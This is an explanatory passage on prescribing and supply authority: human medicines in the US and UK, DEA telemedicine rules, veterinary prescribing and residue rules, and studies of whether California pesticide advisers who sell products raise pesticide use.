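### Grades of authority

Many people who are not physicians can authorize the supply of a medicine, and some routes require no professional. These routes differ mainly in how much judgment each person exercises.

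| Route | Who identifies the condition | Who chooses the medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Over-the-counter purchase | The customer | The customer |
| Emergency refill | The original prescriber | The original prescriber |
| Supply under a written protocol | A pharmacist or nurse, using set criteria | The authors of the protocol |
| UK supplementary prescribing | A doctor or dentist | The supplementary prescriber, within a plan for that patient |
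| Independent prescribing | The prescriber | The prescriber |

Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with graduate clinical training, can prescribe in every US state. A little over half the states let them prescribe without a physician's involvement, while other states require an agreement with a physician or a period of supervision. Dentists and optometrists prescribe within their own fields.

Pharmacists usually have narrower authority. Under a collaborative agreement, a physician may let a pharmacist adjust the dose of a blood thinner after each test. Many states also have protocols that let pharmacists supply contraceptives or medicines for quitting smoking. Idaho goes further and lets pharmacists prescribe for conditions that need no new diagnosis, are minor and usually clear up by themselves, or can be identified with a simple approved test. Pharmacists can treat these conditions without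 much of the diagnostic work that physicians train for.

Emergency refills require even less new judgment, because the patient is already taking the medicine. Ohio expanded its emergency refill law in 2015, after Kevin Houdeshell, a man with diabetes, couldn't renew his insulin prescription over a holiday and died. Such laws typically let a pharmacist dispense a limited supply when they can't reach the prescriber and interrupting treatment would be dangerous. These laws are hard to reconcile with the federal statute, which provides for refills only when the prescriber has authorized them.

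FDA can also switch a medicine from prescription to over-the-counter sale, as it did in 2023 with a naloxone nasal spray, which reverses opioid overdoses. A rule it issued in December 2024 lets companies sell certain medicines without a prescription if each customer first meets an additional condition, for instance by answering health questions in an app that checks whether the product is suitable. The company must show FDA that customers can use the product properly under that condition.

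In the United Kingdom, authority to prescribe depends on the prescriber's profession and the type of prescribing. Independent prescribers assess patients, including those without a diagnosis, and decide on treatment. Besides doctors and dentists, they include nurses, pharmacists, optometrists, physiotherapists, podiatrists, paramedics and therapeutic radiographers who have completed the required additional training. Nurses and pharmacists may prescribe almost any medicine within their competence, while some of the other professions have short lists of the controlled drugs they may prescribe.

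A supplementary prescriber works from a written clinical management plan that a doctor or dentist has agreed for a named patient. The plan might allow a dietitian to change the dose of a diabetes medicine within stated limits and require the dietitian to refer the patient back if their condition changes. British professionals can also supply medicines under a "patient group direction", a protocol that covers everyone who meets its criteria. Clinics often use these for vaccines. In an emergency, a British pharmacist can supply up to 30 days of most prescription medicines if a prescriber has ordered them for the patient before.

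### Controlled substances by video

Before the internet existed, federal law already excluded businesses that dispense drugs "pursuant to diagnosis by mail" from a labeling exemption for dispensed medicines in section 353(b). The main restriction on online prescribing of controlled substances is the Ryan Haight Act of 2008, named after an 18-year-old who died from an overdose of the opioid painkiller Vicodin. A doctor who had never examined him in person had prescribed it through an online pharmacy. The Act generally requires at least one in-person evaluation before a practitioner prescribes a controlled substance online, with exceptions for several forms of telemedicine. It doesn't cover ordinary medicines such as antibiotics, so state law determines whether a video call or an online questionnaire is enough to prescribe those.

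DEA relaxed the requirement in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and has repeatedly extended the temporary rules. Under the extension that DEA (2025) announced, registered practitioners may prescribe Schedule II to V drugs by video to patients they have never met in person. They may also prescribe approved Schedule III to V treatments for opioid addiction by telephone. Two narrower permanent rules, on buprenorphine and on patients of the Department of Veterans Affairs, took effect on December 31, 2025, but practitioners may rely on the looser temporary rules instead. Prosecutors have also charged some online prescribers since the temporary rules began.

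These rules still applied in early December 2026. On December 2, DEA (2026) announced a permanent system that takes effect on January 1, 2027, but practitioners will not need the new registrations immediately because the final rule keeps the temporary authority in force through August 15, 2027. ATA Action (2026), a telemedicine advocacy group that welcomed the rule, expects applications to open around June 15. Practitioners who apply by August 15 may continue prescribing by video while DEA considers their applications.

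The permanent system has two grades. A Telemedicine Prescribing Registration covers Schedules III to V, and an Advanced Telemedicine Prescribing Registration adds Schedule II. *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) lists the seven specialties eligible for the advanced grade: psychiatry, hospice, palliative care, long-term care, pediatrics, neurology and oncology. Psychiatric nurse practitioners and physician assistants qualify for it if they are certified in the specialty or have a practice agreement with a physician who holds the registration. ATA Action criticizes the continued exclusion of general practitioners from the Schedule II list as a limit on access.

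A practitioner who has examined the patient in person at least once doesn't need a special registration. Unless exempt, those who do need one must also get a DEA telemedicine registration for each state where they treat patients, at $55 per state every three years. State law still applies in both the prescriber's state and the patient's, so a federal registration doesn't override a state's limits on what a nurse practitioner may do.

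Special registrants must check the monitoring databases of both states, of every state that shares data with either one, and of any other state where they have reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription. DEA had proposed a nationwide check but concluded it was not feasible. Pharmacies must start reporting data on these prescriptions in 2028, and prescribers in 2032, so DEA will have to wait for much of the evidence on how the system works.

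The DEA also abandoned two proposed limits on Schedule II prescribing. One would have required the prescriber and patient to be in the same state, and the other would have kept telemedicine below half of a practitioner's Schedule II prescriptions. Psychiatric News' *New Rule Allows Controlled Substance Prescribing Via Telehealth—Permanently* (2026) reports that the American Psychiatric Association had warned that the second limit could seriously disrupt care.

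The agency also dropped a proposed registration for telemedicine platforms. A company can therefore recruit patients, design the questionnaire and set appointment lengths without a telemedicine registration, but each clinician who prescribes through its website must have one.

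## Who may prescribe a drug for an animal?

A US veterinarian must have seen an animal in person, or visited the place where it lives, before using or prescribing a drug off-label or ordering medicated feed. The rule is stricter than the one for physicians, who can often prescribe by video to patients they have never met. A veterinary license is similar to a physician's and normally requires a four-year professional degree and a national exam.

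### The veterinarian-client-patient relationship

Suppose a dairy farmer finds a cow with an infected udder and wants an antibiotic for it. The veterinarian needs a veterinarian-client-patient relationship (VCPR) with the farmer and the cow. The federal definition, in section 530.3 of the Code of Federal Regulations, has three parts:

- The veterinarian has taken responsibility for medical judgments about the animal, and the client (its owner or caretaker) has agreed to follow instructions.
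- The veterinarian knows enough about the animal to make at least a general or preliminary diagnosis.
- The veterinarian is readily available if the animal reacts badly or the treatment fails.

The veterinarian must also have seen the animals recently and know how the client keeps them, through an examination or "medically appropriate and timely visits to the premises". A veterinarian who regularly visits the dairy may therefore be able to prescribe for this cow after a telephone call. FDA's *GFI #263*, a set of answers for farmers, confirms that veterinarians generally need not examine each animal. Patients don't have to promise physicians that they will follow instructions, but the client's promise makes sense on a farm because the farmer will give most of the doses and has to keep the cow's milk off the market.

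FDA holds that telemedicine alone cannot satisfy this definition. The agency stopped enforcing the visit requirement in March 2020 because of the pandemic and resumed on February 21, 2023, according to the American Veterinary Medical Association's news item *FDA to resume enforcement of all federal VCPR requirements for veterinary telemedicine* (2023). Once the relationship exists, the veterinarian can maintain it by video between visits.

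The federal definition of a veterinarian-client-patient relationship (VCPR) applies only to extralabel prescriptions and orders for medicated feed, according to Animal Health Digest's *Clarifying the recission of the FDA VCPR waiver* (2022), which summarizes a telemedicine association's view. If a veterinarian prescribes a drug as labeled, state law determines what kind of relationship the veterinarian must first have with the client and animal.

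### States disagree about video

In about 2024, 19 states ruled out forming the veterinarian-client-patient relationship by video and eight expressly allowed it, according to the American Animal Hospital Association's article *The patchwork quilt of state veterinary telehealth laws*. Another 22 required the veterinarian to have "seen" or "become acquainted" with the animal, which left it unclear whether video was enough. New York's law did not mention the relationship.

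Legislators have since loosened the rules in some states and tightened them in others. EquiManagement's *Ohio Lawmakers Loosen Veterinary Telemedicine Rule* reports that Ohio allowed more telemedicine through a clause in a budget bill of more than 3,000 pages, in a year when similar attempts failed in four other states. Cushing (2026) notes that South Carolina has written the in-person requirement into its law. The table shows how widely the states' rules differ. Its entries for California and Florida come from AAHA, and the one for Rhode Island comes from Vet Candy's *Rhode Island Just Legalized Veterinary Telemedicine* (2026). The others come from the statutes: the Alabama Legislature's *SB85* (2026), the Arizona Legislature's *Senate Bill 1286* (2026) and the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2247* (2026).

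| State | Can a video visit create the relationship? | Limits on prescribing after video alone |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama | No | No prescriptions |
| Washington, from July 2027 | Only if the animal cannot get to a clinic or its condition is urgent | Three months; 14 days for antimicrobials and anti-inflammatory drugs |
| Arizona | Yes, except for commercial food animals | 30 days, renewable once; a single period of 14 days for antimicrobials; no controlled substances |
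| Rhode Island | Yes | 30 days, renewable once; no controlled substances |
| Florida | Yes | 14 days for most drugs; no extralabel use or controlled substances |
| California | Yes | Six months before another examination; 14 days for antimicrobials; no controlled substances |

Under California's statute, reproduced by CounselStack, an audio call or a questionnaire also cannot create the relationship. This rules out websites that send prescription drugs to anyone who fills in a form.

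State permission does not override the federal rule. A California veterinarian who has seen a cat only by video may prescribe a drug approved for cats, but not a human medicine, because giving a human medicine to a cat is extralabel use. Veterinarians routinely treat pets with human medicines, so the rule limits video practice even in the most permissive states.

Mark Cushing, a lawyer who campaigns to let vets establish relationships with clients and their animals by video, gave AAHA the example of a woman in her 80s who cannot get her two cats into carriers and across town. He says opponents would leave those cats with no care. AVMA opposes relationships formed only by video. Its chief veterinary officer, Gail Golab, told AAHA that remote care can be the wrong care and can weaken the incentive to bring clinics to poorly served areas. Most licensing boards agree with AVMA, according to a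 resolution passed by their association, AAVSB (2025).

EquiManagement reports another argument for the in-person rule, that animals cannot tell a doctor how they feel. Babies can't either, and physicians see them by video, so this seems a weak reason for a complete ban. The case for the rule is much stronger for livestock, where a mistake can put drug residues into food. Arizona excludes commercial food animals for this or a similar reason, and Washington will require commercial farms to have a written agreement with a veterinarian, who must visit at least once a year if telehealth fills the gaps between examinations. For a house cat, Washington's exceptions for hardship and urgency look like a reasonable compromise.

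These statutes also restrict advice. Alabama's definition of veterinary medicine includes recommendations about diagnosing or treating an animal. Without a VCPR, an Alabama veterinarian may assess how urgently an animal needs to be seen, but may not diagnose or treat it. Washington will let veterinarians without a VCPR give "teleadvice", which is guidance not specific to a particular animal's health, illness or injury. California draws a similar line for pesticide advice. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court held that Texas violated a retired veterinarian's free-speech rights by applying its examination rule to emailed advice.

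### Conditions for departing from the label

Part 530 of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the conditions for extralabel use under the Animal Medicinal Drug Use Clarification Act of 1994. The animal's health must be in danger, so a farmer cannot use a drug extralabel to make healthy cattle grow faster. Farmers and other laypeople may depart from the label only under a veterinarian's supervision.

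The veterinarian must first look for a suitable approved product. If a company sells an animal drug with the same active ingredient, in the right form and strength and labeled for the purpose, the veterinarian must use it unless it is clinically ineffective. The veterinarian may not choose an alternative just because it is less expensive. For a food animal, the veterinarian may use a human medicine only if no drug approved for food animals would work, even if used extralabel.

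If the dairy cow still needs extralabel treatment, the veterinarian must make a careful diagnosis and set a substantially longer withdrawal period, which is the wait between the last dose and the sale of milk or meat. The veterinarian must also make sure that the farm can identify the treated cow and that the treatment leaves no illegal residue. If nobody has data on whether a human medicine is safe in food, the cow and its milk must stay out of the food supply.

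Veterinarians must record the drug, the condition, the species, the dose, the length of treatment, the number of animals and any withdrawal period. They must keep these records for at least two years and let FDA inspect and copy them.

FDA can also ban extralabel use of a drug in food animals if that use endangers public health or if no adequate test for the drug's residues exists. The list includes chloramphenicol, an antibiotic that in rare cases destroys a person's bone marrow, and the glycopeptides, which include the hospital antibiotic vancomycin. Some bans are partial. In cattle, pigs, chickens and turkeys, a veterinarian may not change the labeled dose of most cephalosporin antibiotics or use them extralabel for prevention, but may use them at the labeled dose to treat a disease not on the label. FDA bans extralabel use of influenza drugs in chickens, turkeys and ducks. It has a similar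 list for pets, but no drugs are on it.

### Working out a withdrawal period

The withdrawal period on a drug's label is for the labeled dose. If the veterinarian changes the dose, that period may be too short, and someone has to estimate how long the residue will take to fall to the tolerance, the legal maximum in food.

In the simplest model, the residue falls by half in a fixed time, called the half-life. Suppose the residue in the cow's milk starts at 8 times the tolerance and halves each day. It falls to 4 times the tolerance after one day, 2 times after two days and exactly the tolerance after three. If the veterinarian doubles the dose, the residue starts at 16 times the tolerance and needs four days. In general:

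days to wait = half-life in days × log₂(starting residue ÷ tolerance)

Doubling the dose adds only one half-life to the wait, but a mistake about the half-life can matter more. If the infection slows the cow's metabolism so that the residue halves every two days, even the labeled dose requires a six-day wait.

Real residues often don't follow this curve. A drug may leave the blood quickly but persist in the kidneys, in fat or around the injection site. At high doses, the liver may reach the limit of what it can break down, so doubling the dose adds more than one half-life to the wait. Repeated doses can accumulate, and animals differ in age, health and milk production. A waiting period based on an average half-life would leave many animals above the tolerance, so FDA allows for some of this variation when it sets the period on a label. For meat, it usually estimates the time by which residues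 in 99 percent of animals would be below the tolerance, with 95 percent statistical confidence.

FDA sets each residue tolerance for a particular drug in a particular species, and if a species has no tolerance for a drug, any detectable residue can be illegal. Part 530 lets FDA set "safe levels" where no tolerance exists, but the regulation lists none.

US veterinarians can get estimated withdrawal intervals from the Food Animal Residue Avoidance Databank (FARAD), which several veterinary schools run with federal funding. A veterinarian submits the drug, dose, route and species, and FARAD's specialists recommend an interval based on published studies and models of how the drug moves through the body. The veterinarian remains responsible if the milk tests positive for drug residue.

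### Medicated feed and the end of over-the-counter antibiotics

Veterinarians' freedom to depart from a drug's label does not extend to drugs given in feed. Section 558.6 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires a Veterinary Feed Directive (VFD), a written order from a licensed veterinarian, before anyone feeds certain drugs to animals. The order must exactly follow the approved conditions of use, including species, disease, drug level and duration. It expires after six months at most, and refills are lawful only if the label provides for them.

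The feed distributor provides a second check, much as a pesticide dealer does in California. The distributor may fill an order only if the order is complete and the feed matches both the order and the approved conditions. The veterinarian, the distributor and the farmer must each keep a copy of the order for two years.

A veterinary feed directive (VFD) also requires a veterinarian-client-patient relationship (VCPR). The state's definition of a VCPR applies if it includes the key elements of the federal definition. Otherwise, the federal definition applies. According to FDA's *Does the State or Federal VCPR Definition Apply to a Lawful VFD*, last updated in 2021, veterinarians followed the state definition in 30 states and the federal definition in the other 20 and the District of Columbia.

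The ban on extralabel use of medicated feed makes it harder to treat species such as sheep, goats and pheasants, for which companies have sought few approvals. FDA's *CPG Sec. 615.115 Extralabel Use of Medicated Feeds for Minor Species* (2019) advises agency staff on when not to enforce the ban for these animals. The use remains unlawful, and the policy gives farmers no legal right to it.

FDA brought most antibiotics under veterinary control by persuading drug companies to change their labels. It focused on "medically important" antimicrobials, those important for treating people. Under Guidance 213, companies moved the products used in feed and water to VFD or prescription status and removed growth promotion from the approved uses. Sales for livestock fell soon afterwards. FDA (2021) estimated that about 96 percent of medically important antimicrobials used in animals were then under veterinary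 oversight.

The remaining 4 percent included injectable antibiotics that a farmer could buy at a feed store. Guidance 263 gave their makers two years, until June 11, 2023, to switch them to prescription status. FDA (2023) announced that every affected company had either done so or given up its approval. Stores could sell their remaining stock. A farmer with a prescription can still buy from a store or distributor instead of from the veterinarian, subject to state law.

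Some feed labels still don't clearly limit how long animals may receive the drug, even though the label is the main restriction on a feed order. Covington's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Duration Limits for Medically Important Antimicrobials in Livestock* (2026) describes FDA's response, Guidance 273, from February 2026. FDA asks companies to state a typical duration and a maximum, with the words "Do not feed for more than X days." Veterinarians should consider the typical duration first but may go up to the maximum. FDA expects the revised labels within about three years.

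### The European Union's ordered steps

EU Regulation 2019/6, which has applied since January 2022, requires a veterinary prescription for all animal antimicrobials and most medicines for food animals. The veterinarian must first carry out a clinical examination or "other proper assessment" of the animals' health. An antimicrobial prescription is valid for five days, compared with up to six months for an American feed order.

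The regulation bans using antimicrobials routinely or to make up for poor hygiene or bad farm management. A veterinarian may prescribe an antibiotic to prevent disease only for an individual animal, and only in exceptional cases when the risk of infection is very high and the consequences are likely to be severe. Treating a whole group after some animals fall ill is lawful if the disease is likely to spread and no suitable alternative exists. US law is looser because a feed label can still permit preventive use across a whole herd.

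For off-label use, EU veterinarians follow an order of preference known as the cascade. If no authorized product in the country suits a food-producing land animal, the veterinarian goes through these steps:

1. Use a medicine authorized in that country or another EU country for food-producing land animals, even if it is for a different species or disease.
2. If there is none, use a medicine authorized in that country for animals that people don't eat, for the same disease.
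3. Failing that, use a human medicine.
4. As a last resort, have a medicine made up specially.

The drug's active substance must also be on the EU's list of those permitted in food animals.

The EU sets the minimum withdrawal period by formula, while US rules require a "substantially extended" period with scientific support. For meat, the EU minimum is usually one and a half times the longest period on the label, or 28 days if the medicine is not authorized for food animals. A similar multiplier applies to milk. If the label in the cow example said three days, the minimum would be four and a half days, which is enough for the doubled dose, which needs four, but not for the cow that clears the drug slowly, which needs six. The formula is easy to apply and check, but a veterinarian must still recognize when an animal needs longer.

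### Britain's limited license

In Great Britain, people who are not veterinarians can prescribe some animal medicines. The Veterinary Medicines Regulations 2013 divide products into four classes:

| Class | Who may authorize the supply | Typical products |
|---|---|---|
| POM-V | A veterinarian | Antibiotics |
| POM-VPS | A veterinarian, pharmacist or suitably qualified person | Many wormers for sheep, cattle and horses |
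| NFA-VPS | The same three, without a prescription | Some flea and worm treatments for pets |
| AVM-GSL | Any retailer | Milder flea and worm treatments |

A suitably qualified person (SQP) is often an employee of a farm supplier, a saddlery or a pet shop. SQPs train and take examinations for particular groups of animals, such as farm animals, horses or pets, and must register with an approved body and keep up their training. Before supplying a product, they must explain how to give it safely and be satisfied that the customer is competent and intends to use the product for an authorized purpose, but they don't have to examine the animal. Only veterinarians may use the cascade, so a customer who needs an antibiotic or an off-label treatment has to see a veterinarian.

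The SQP qualification is a limited license, tied to a class of products and to the uses on their labels. It requires much less training than a veterinary degree because the government has already decided which medicines may be supplied without a clinical examination. EU law allows similar national schemes if they existed when the regulation entered into force, but excludes antimicrobials and any medicine that needs a veterinarian's diagnosis.

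The class restricts which medicines an SQP may supply, but it doesn't ensure that the animal has the disease the medicine treats. A farmer may ask for a wormer for sheep that are thin because of bad teeth or a chronic infection, and an SQP who has never seen the sheep may not find out. SQPs also tend to work for the business that sells the product, as many California pest control advisers do. Overusing wormers can also cause harm beyond the farm, because it favors resistant worms, which are now widespread in British flocks.

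## Have the rules on pesticide advice worked?

Rules on pesticide advice can fail if advisers ignore them, or if officials miss violations or let them pass with a warning. Even full compliance may leave pesticide use, and the harm it does, unchanged. California publishes a good deal about inspections and fines, and two researchers have used its records to test whether advisers who sell pesticides lead growers to use more. Much less is known about how often advisers break the rules.

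### Inspections in California

County agricultural commissioners do most of the inspecting. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Enforcement* gives their totals for January to June 2025: 8,131 inspections of pesticide use, 2,660 of pest control businesses and headquarters, and 646 of fieldworker safety. Counties are also responsible for inspecting advisers' operations and records, but the table doesn't list advisers separately, so it doesn't show how many recommendations inspectors read or how many of those conflicted with a label.

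A county could fill this gap fairly cheaply. Advisers must already hand over copies of their recommendations on request, so an inspector could draw a random sample each year and check the doses, crops and waiting periods against the labels. Without such a sample, a low count of adviser violations could mean either that advisers are careful or that few people check.

The California Department of Pesticide Regulation also checks the work of county inspectors. Its *DPR Highlights 2024-2026* reports 433 oversight inspections of county programs in 2025, along with 155 inspections of places that sell pesticides and 50 of places that produce them. In December 2025 the department launched a public dashboard of permits, inspections and enforcement actions, which users can filter by county and date.

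### Warnings, fines and licenses

Most violations that counties act on seem to end in a warning. Two advocacy groups, the California Rural Legal Assistance Foundation and Californians for Pesticide Reform (CRLAF and CPR 2025), counted 2,251 warning letters and violation notices in the state's data for 2023, compared with 578 agricultural and 281 structural penalties. Penalties were about 28 percent of the total, although one case can produce both a notice and a later fine.

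The groups also point to an investigation by the news outlet Capital & Main into businesses that counties had cited repeatedly between January 2018 and early 2024. It found more than 240 businesses that each had violations in three or more counties, with at least 1,268 violations in total. For 48 percent of those violations, the business received only a warning letter. These figures cover all kinds of pesticide business, so they are weak evidence about advisers in particular.

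Counties set fines according to the class of the violation. In June 2026 the state proposed raising the minimum fines and redrawing the classes (California Department of Pesticide Regulation, *Initial Statement of Reasons and Public Report*, 2026). Collins and Narigon's *California DPR Announces Proposed Revisions to Enforcement Response Regulations* (2026) gives the range of fines for Class C.

| Class | Type of violation | Current fine | Proposed fine |
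|---|---|---|---|
| A | Caused a hazard to health, property or the environment | $700 to $15,000 | $3,000 to $15,000 for health hazards; $1,200 to $15,000 for the others |
| B | Broke a rule that reduces risk | $250 to $3,000 | $300 to $3,000 |
| C | Broke a rule that does not itself reduce risk | $50 to $400 | No increase proposed |

The proposal would put advisers' failure to register with a county in Class C. A recommendation that contradicts a label would fall into Class B, or Class A if it caused a hazard. A county can forgo a fine for a Class B violation only if the offender's recent record is clean enough and the county sends the state a "decision report" justifying a milder response. The proposal would increase the years of an offender's record that counties must review from two to five by 2030.

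The department concedes that counties have classified similar violations differently. An EPA audit published in February 2023 found that counties met expectations in serious cases, but recommended more consistent fines and checking each offender's record statewide. A business that moves between counties can look like a first offender in each.

The time limits are also poorly matched. Counties have three years to start an enforcement action, but most advisers must keep their recommendations for only one year.

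Losing a license would hurt an adviser far more than a $250 fine, but outsiders can't tell from the department's enforcement page how many advisers lose theirs in a typical year. The page links to case lists for illegal residues and unregistered products, but it has no running list of license actions and refers readers to the department's news announcements instead.

Growers who receive bad advice can also sue. *A Modern Tale of the Fox Guarding the Hen House* describes a lawsuit by the blueberry grower G & M Farms against the pesticide distributor Britz-Simplot. The grower said that in 2010 the distributor's adviser recommended and sold a product as tested and safe for blueberries, and that it ruined or damaged most of the crop. A lawsuit like this can compensate for one loss, but only if the grower can trace the damage to the advice.

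### Do advisers who sell pesticides increase their use?

Critics have long argued that an adviser who earns commission on pesticides will recommend too many of them. The entomologist Robert van den Bosch made this case in *The Pesticide Conspiracy* in the 1970s. A bill to separate advice from sales failed in California in 1971, when the state first required advisers to have licenses. *Fox Guarding the Hen House* reports that nearly 90 percent of advisers work for distributors.

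The early evidence supported the critics. In a 1977 study of cotton and citrus growers in California's San Joaquin Valley, the economist Darwin Hall found that those who used sales advisers spent about twice as much on pesticides as those who paid independent advisers a flat fee. However, the gap was shrinking during the few years he studied, in the early 1970s. Two later surveys, of almond growers in 2005 and cotton growers in 2007, found no significant difference. All three studies relied on questionnaires.

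*Conflicts of interest, risk aversion, and pesticide use in California agriculture* (Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer, 2025) used far more data. California growers must report the pesticides they apply, and since late 2011 counties have used a shared permit database with a field for the grower's adviser. The researchers linked the two sets of records for 2012 to 2021. They then searched company websites, LinkedIn, trade journals and obituaries to find out who employed each adviser, and sorted the advisers into four groups.

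| Group | Source of income | Crop-years with only this group |
|---|---|---|
| Sales advisers | Salary and commission from a pesticide retailer | 276,419 |
| Independent advisers | A flat fee from each grower, with no pesticide sales | 102,748 |
| Farm staff | Salary from a single farm | 39,694 |
| Farmers with their own license | Their own crops | 6,351 |

The data cover 1,412,419 crop-years (one crop grown in one field by one farmer in one year), but the researchers could identify the advisers for only 592,068. *PCAs, Conflicts of Interest, and Pesticide Use in California Agriculture* (2025), their article for the advisers' trade magazine, gives the years as 2011 to 2020 and mentions only the larger total, which makes the comparison sound bigger than it was.

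Growers of lettuce and alfalfa use very different amounts of pesticide whoever advises them, so a simple average for each group would mislead. The researchers fitted a statistical model of roughly this form:

log(pesticide use) = adviser groups + crop + county + year + field size + farm size + organic or conventional + farmer

The logarithm turns each effect into a percentage, so a 5 percent difference counts equally in a heavily sprayed crop and a lightly sprayed one. The last term allows for each farmer's own habits. If a farm had one sales adviser and one independent adviser, the researchers counted it as half in each group. They ran the model for three measures of use: the number of products applied, their total weight per hectare, and the weight of the active ingredients.

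Growers with sales advisers used slightly less pesticide than growers with independent advisers on all three measures, by 1 to 5 percent according to the magazine article. The researchers also compared the two groups on each measure in the ten best-represented crops. In these 30 comparisons, use was higher with independent advisers in 11, higher with sales advisers in 3, and not clearly different in 16. Sales advisers' clients also used fewer products sold by only one company, which are usually still under patent and more expensive.

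One result did fit the critics' theory. The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Drivers of Agricultural Pesticide Use in California* reports that growers with sales advisers used 8.4 percent more adjuvants, which are additives that help a spray spread, stick or avoid drifting. The increase appeared in the number of adjuvants per application but not in their total weight.

Advisers and retailers told the researchers why commissions might matter so little. Companies base commissions on profit, and margins are thin on pesticides but wider on adjuvants. Advisers earn more by adding clients than by selling more to existing ones, and growers can turn down a recommendation or leave if they feel overcharged. The adjuvant result fits the point about margins. So does the account of an anonymous adviser in *Fox Guarding the Hen House*, who admitted that advisers look at which products bring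 them the highest gross profit. Commissions may therefore have more effect on which products advisers recommend than on how much they recommend.

The largest difference was on farms advised by their own staff. These farms used considerably more pesticide against insects, mites and plant diseases, which can spread through a crop very quickly, but not against weeds, which spread slowly. Rosenheim and Culshaw-Maurer suggest that staff advisers spray as a precaution, because they could lose their only job after one bad outbreak. The two researchers had not predicted which group would show this pattern, so they treat the explanation as tentative.

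### How far the California result goes

The study is good evidence that commissions do not greatly increase pesticide use in California today. A doubling like the one Hall reported would be very hard to miss in this much data. A small effect could still be hidden, because growers choose their advisers. The researchers point to surveys in which growers who rely heavily on pesticides tended to have sales advisers. That should have made sales advisers look worse, so it strengthens the result. But growers with severe pest problems may be more willing to pay for independent advice, which would make sales advisers look better, and the records don't show how many pests each field had.

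The data also leave out fields that received no reportable chemicals all year. The researchers don't expect this to favor any group, but if an adviser persuaded a grower to spray nothing, the results would not include that field. The weight of a pesticide also doesn't measure its harm, since a kilogram of sulfur counts the same as a kilogram of a potent insecticide.

The California Department of Pesticide Regulation paid for the work. The researchers have published their code and the anonymized data as *Pesticide use in California agriculture with information on pest control advisors* (2025), so readers can rerun much of the analysis.

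The study can't show what licensing achieves, because every adviser in the four groups had a license. A test of licensing would have to compare them with unlicensed advisers, or compare California before and after 1971 with a similar state that made no change. Hall's gap shrank in the years just after licensing began, but without such a comparison nobody can say whether licensing was the reason. Growers who use no adviser would also make a useful comparison, but they are scarce. In a survey of 453 California almond growers in 2000, 97 percent relied on licensed advisers.

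The pesticide records also show what growers applied, which may differ from what their advisers recommended. Lee (2026), in *Report on CDFA Project ‘Evaluating SPM adoption by Pest Control Advisors (PCAs)’*, looked at recommendations directly. The California Department of Food and Agriculture and the advisers' trade association paid 118 advisers $2,000 each to record what they recommended for one field through a growing season. In 2025 the advisers submitted 2,084 observations, each about one pest on one date. On average, they recommended no action in 34 percent of cases and a conventional pesticide in 28 percent.

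Lee's summary says that advisers recommend no action "in the majority of circumstances", but the figure was 34 percent. The advisers were paid volunteers who knew that their association was collecting the reports, and careful advisers were probably more likely to sign up. Still, half of them worked for companies that sell farm chemicals, and the advisers as a whole recommended spraying in well under half of cases. This is evidence against the view that advisers prescribe a product on every visit.

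### Public and private advice in Switzerland

A Swiss study found that the type of adviser matters. In *Does it matter who advises farmers?*, Wuepper, Roleff and Finger (2020) surveyed 733 fruit growers dealing with *Drosophila suzukii*, an invasive fruit fly. Growers advised by public services were 9 to 10 percent more likely to use preventive measures such as nets. Those advised by private services, which had links to pesticide companies, were 8 to 9 percent more likely to use synthetic insecticides. The results held after the researchers adjusted for other differences between the growers.

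The two studies can be reconciled because they compared different groups. The Swiss study compared public advisers with private ones, while the Californian one compared private advisers with each other and excluded government employees. Sales and independent advisers could give similar advice while public advisers differ from both. A public service can recommend a net without losing a sale, or losing a client if the net fails.

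The studies also measured different things. The Swiss survey covered the methods growers used against one new pest, when many of them were presumably still unsure what worked and advice could make a large difference. The California study measured total pesticide use on 223 crops, where most growers had years of experience, and would not have recorded the use of nets. The Swiss growers also chose their own advisers, and the researchers' checks may not rule out that those who already preferred insecticides went to private ones.

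If both results are right, separating advice from sales may achieve less than its supporters hope, while paying for public advisers may achieve more.

### After the rules changed in Quebec, France and the EU

Pesticide use changed most in Quebec. Before the province's agronomist rule took effect, nearly all of its corn seed and about half of its soybean seed was coated with neonicotinoids. Within a few years, growers were planting almost no coated seed. Geneviève Labrie and colleagues had tested the coating at 84 sites in Quebec from 2012 to 2016, and they concluded in 2020 that it was useful in less than 5 percent of cases.

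Agronomists' judgment does not explain all of this. Once growers needed paperwork for neonicotinoid seed, suppliers had good reason to offer something else, and many growers switched to seed coated with a diamide insecticide, which did not need a prescription at the time. The rule therefore reduced use of the listed products much more than it reduced routine insecticide use. Sales of atrazine and chlorpyrifos also fell, but Canada's federal regulator was withdrawing chlorpyrifos anyway.

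France's separation of advice from sales disappointed even people who had supported its aims. In July 2023 two members of the National Assembly, Dominique Potier and Stéphane Travert, reported that the reform had not worked. Most distributors had kept selling and given up advising, and there were too few independent advisers to replace them. Few farmers had obtained the compulsory strategic advice. Some sales staff went on advising informally, without the written record the old system required. Parliament partially repealed the reform in 2025, less than five years after the separation took effect, which left little time to measure any change in pesticide use. The French experience is better evidence about the supply of advisers than about the effect of commissions, and it suggests that a government that bans the usual source of advice has to make sure farmers have another.

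Official reviews of the EU directive describe slow and uneven progress. The European Court of Auditors concluded in 2020 that the EU had made limited progress in measuring and reducing the risks of pesticides. Sales had stayed at around 350,000 tonnes a year since 2011. The auditors found that farmers had little incentive to try other methods before spraying, although the law required them to follow integrated pest management. In the same year, the European Commission reported that fewer than one in three member states had reviewed their national plans on time. Member states had by then trained and certified millions of pesticide users. These findings do not show what effect certifying advisers had, because the directive changed many rules at once and each country applied them differently.

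### Sales that bypass the adviser

Online sellers can ship a pesticide to a buyer without any adviser or local dealer seeing the order. In May 2024, a county biologist in Solano County, California, was inspecting parcels for invasive pests and found four boxes of the weedkiller 2,4-D addressed to someone without a permit. The seller was Keystone Pest Solutions, an Idaho dealer. Wine Industry Advisor's *DPR Files Accusation Against Pesticide Dealer Over Unlawful Sales* (2025) reports that the state accused the company of 159 violations over four years, covering about 80 percent of its sales of restricted materials in California. In July 2026, the California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *California Takes Action Against Pesticide Dealer for Illegal Sales* (2026) announced a fine of nearly $200,000 and action against the dealer's license.

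The company held a California dealer's license throughout, so licensing did not prevent the sales, though it meant the state could take the license away. The state discovered the pattern only because an inspector looking for insects happened to open a delivery that revealed it.

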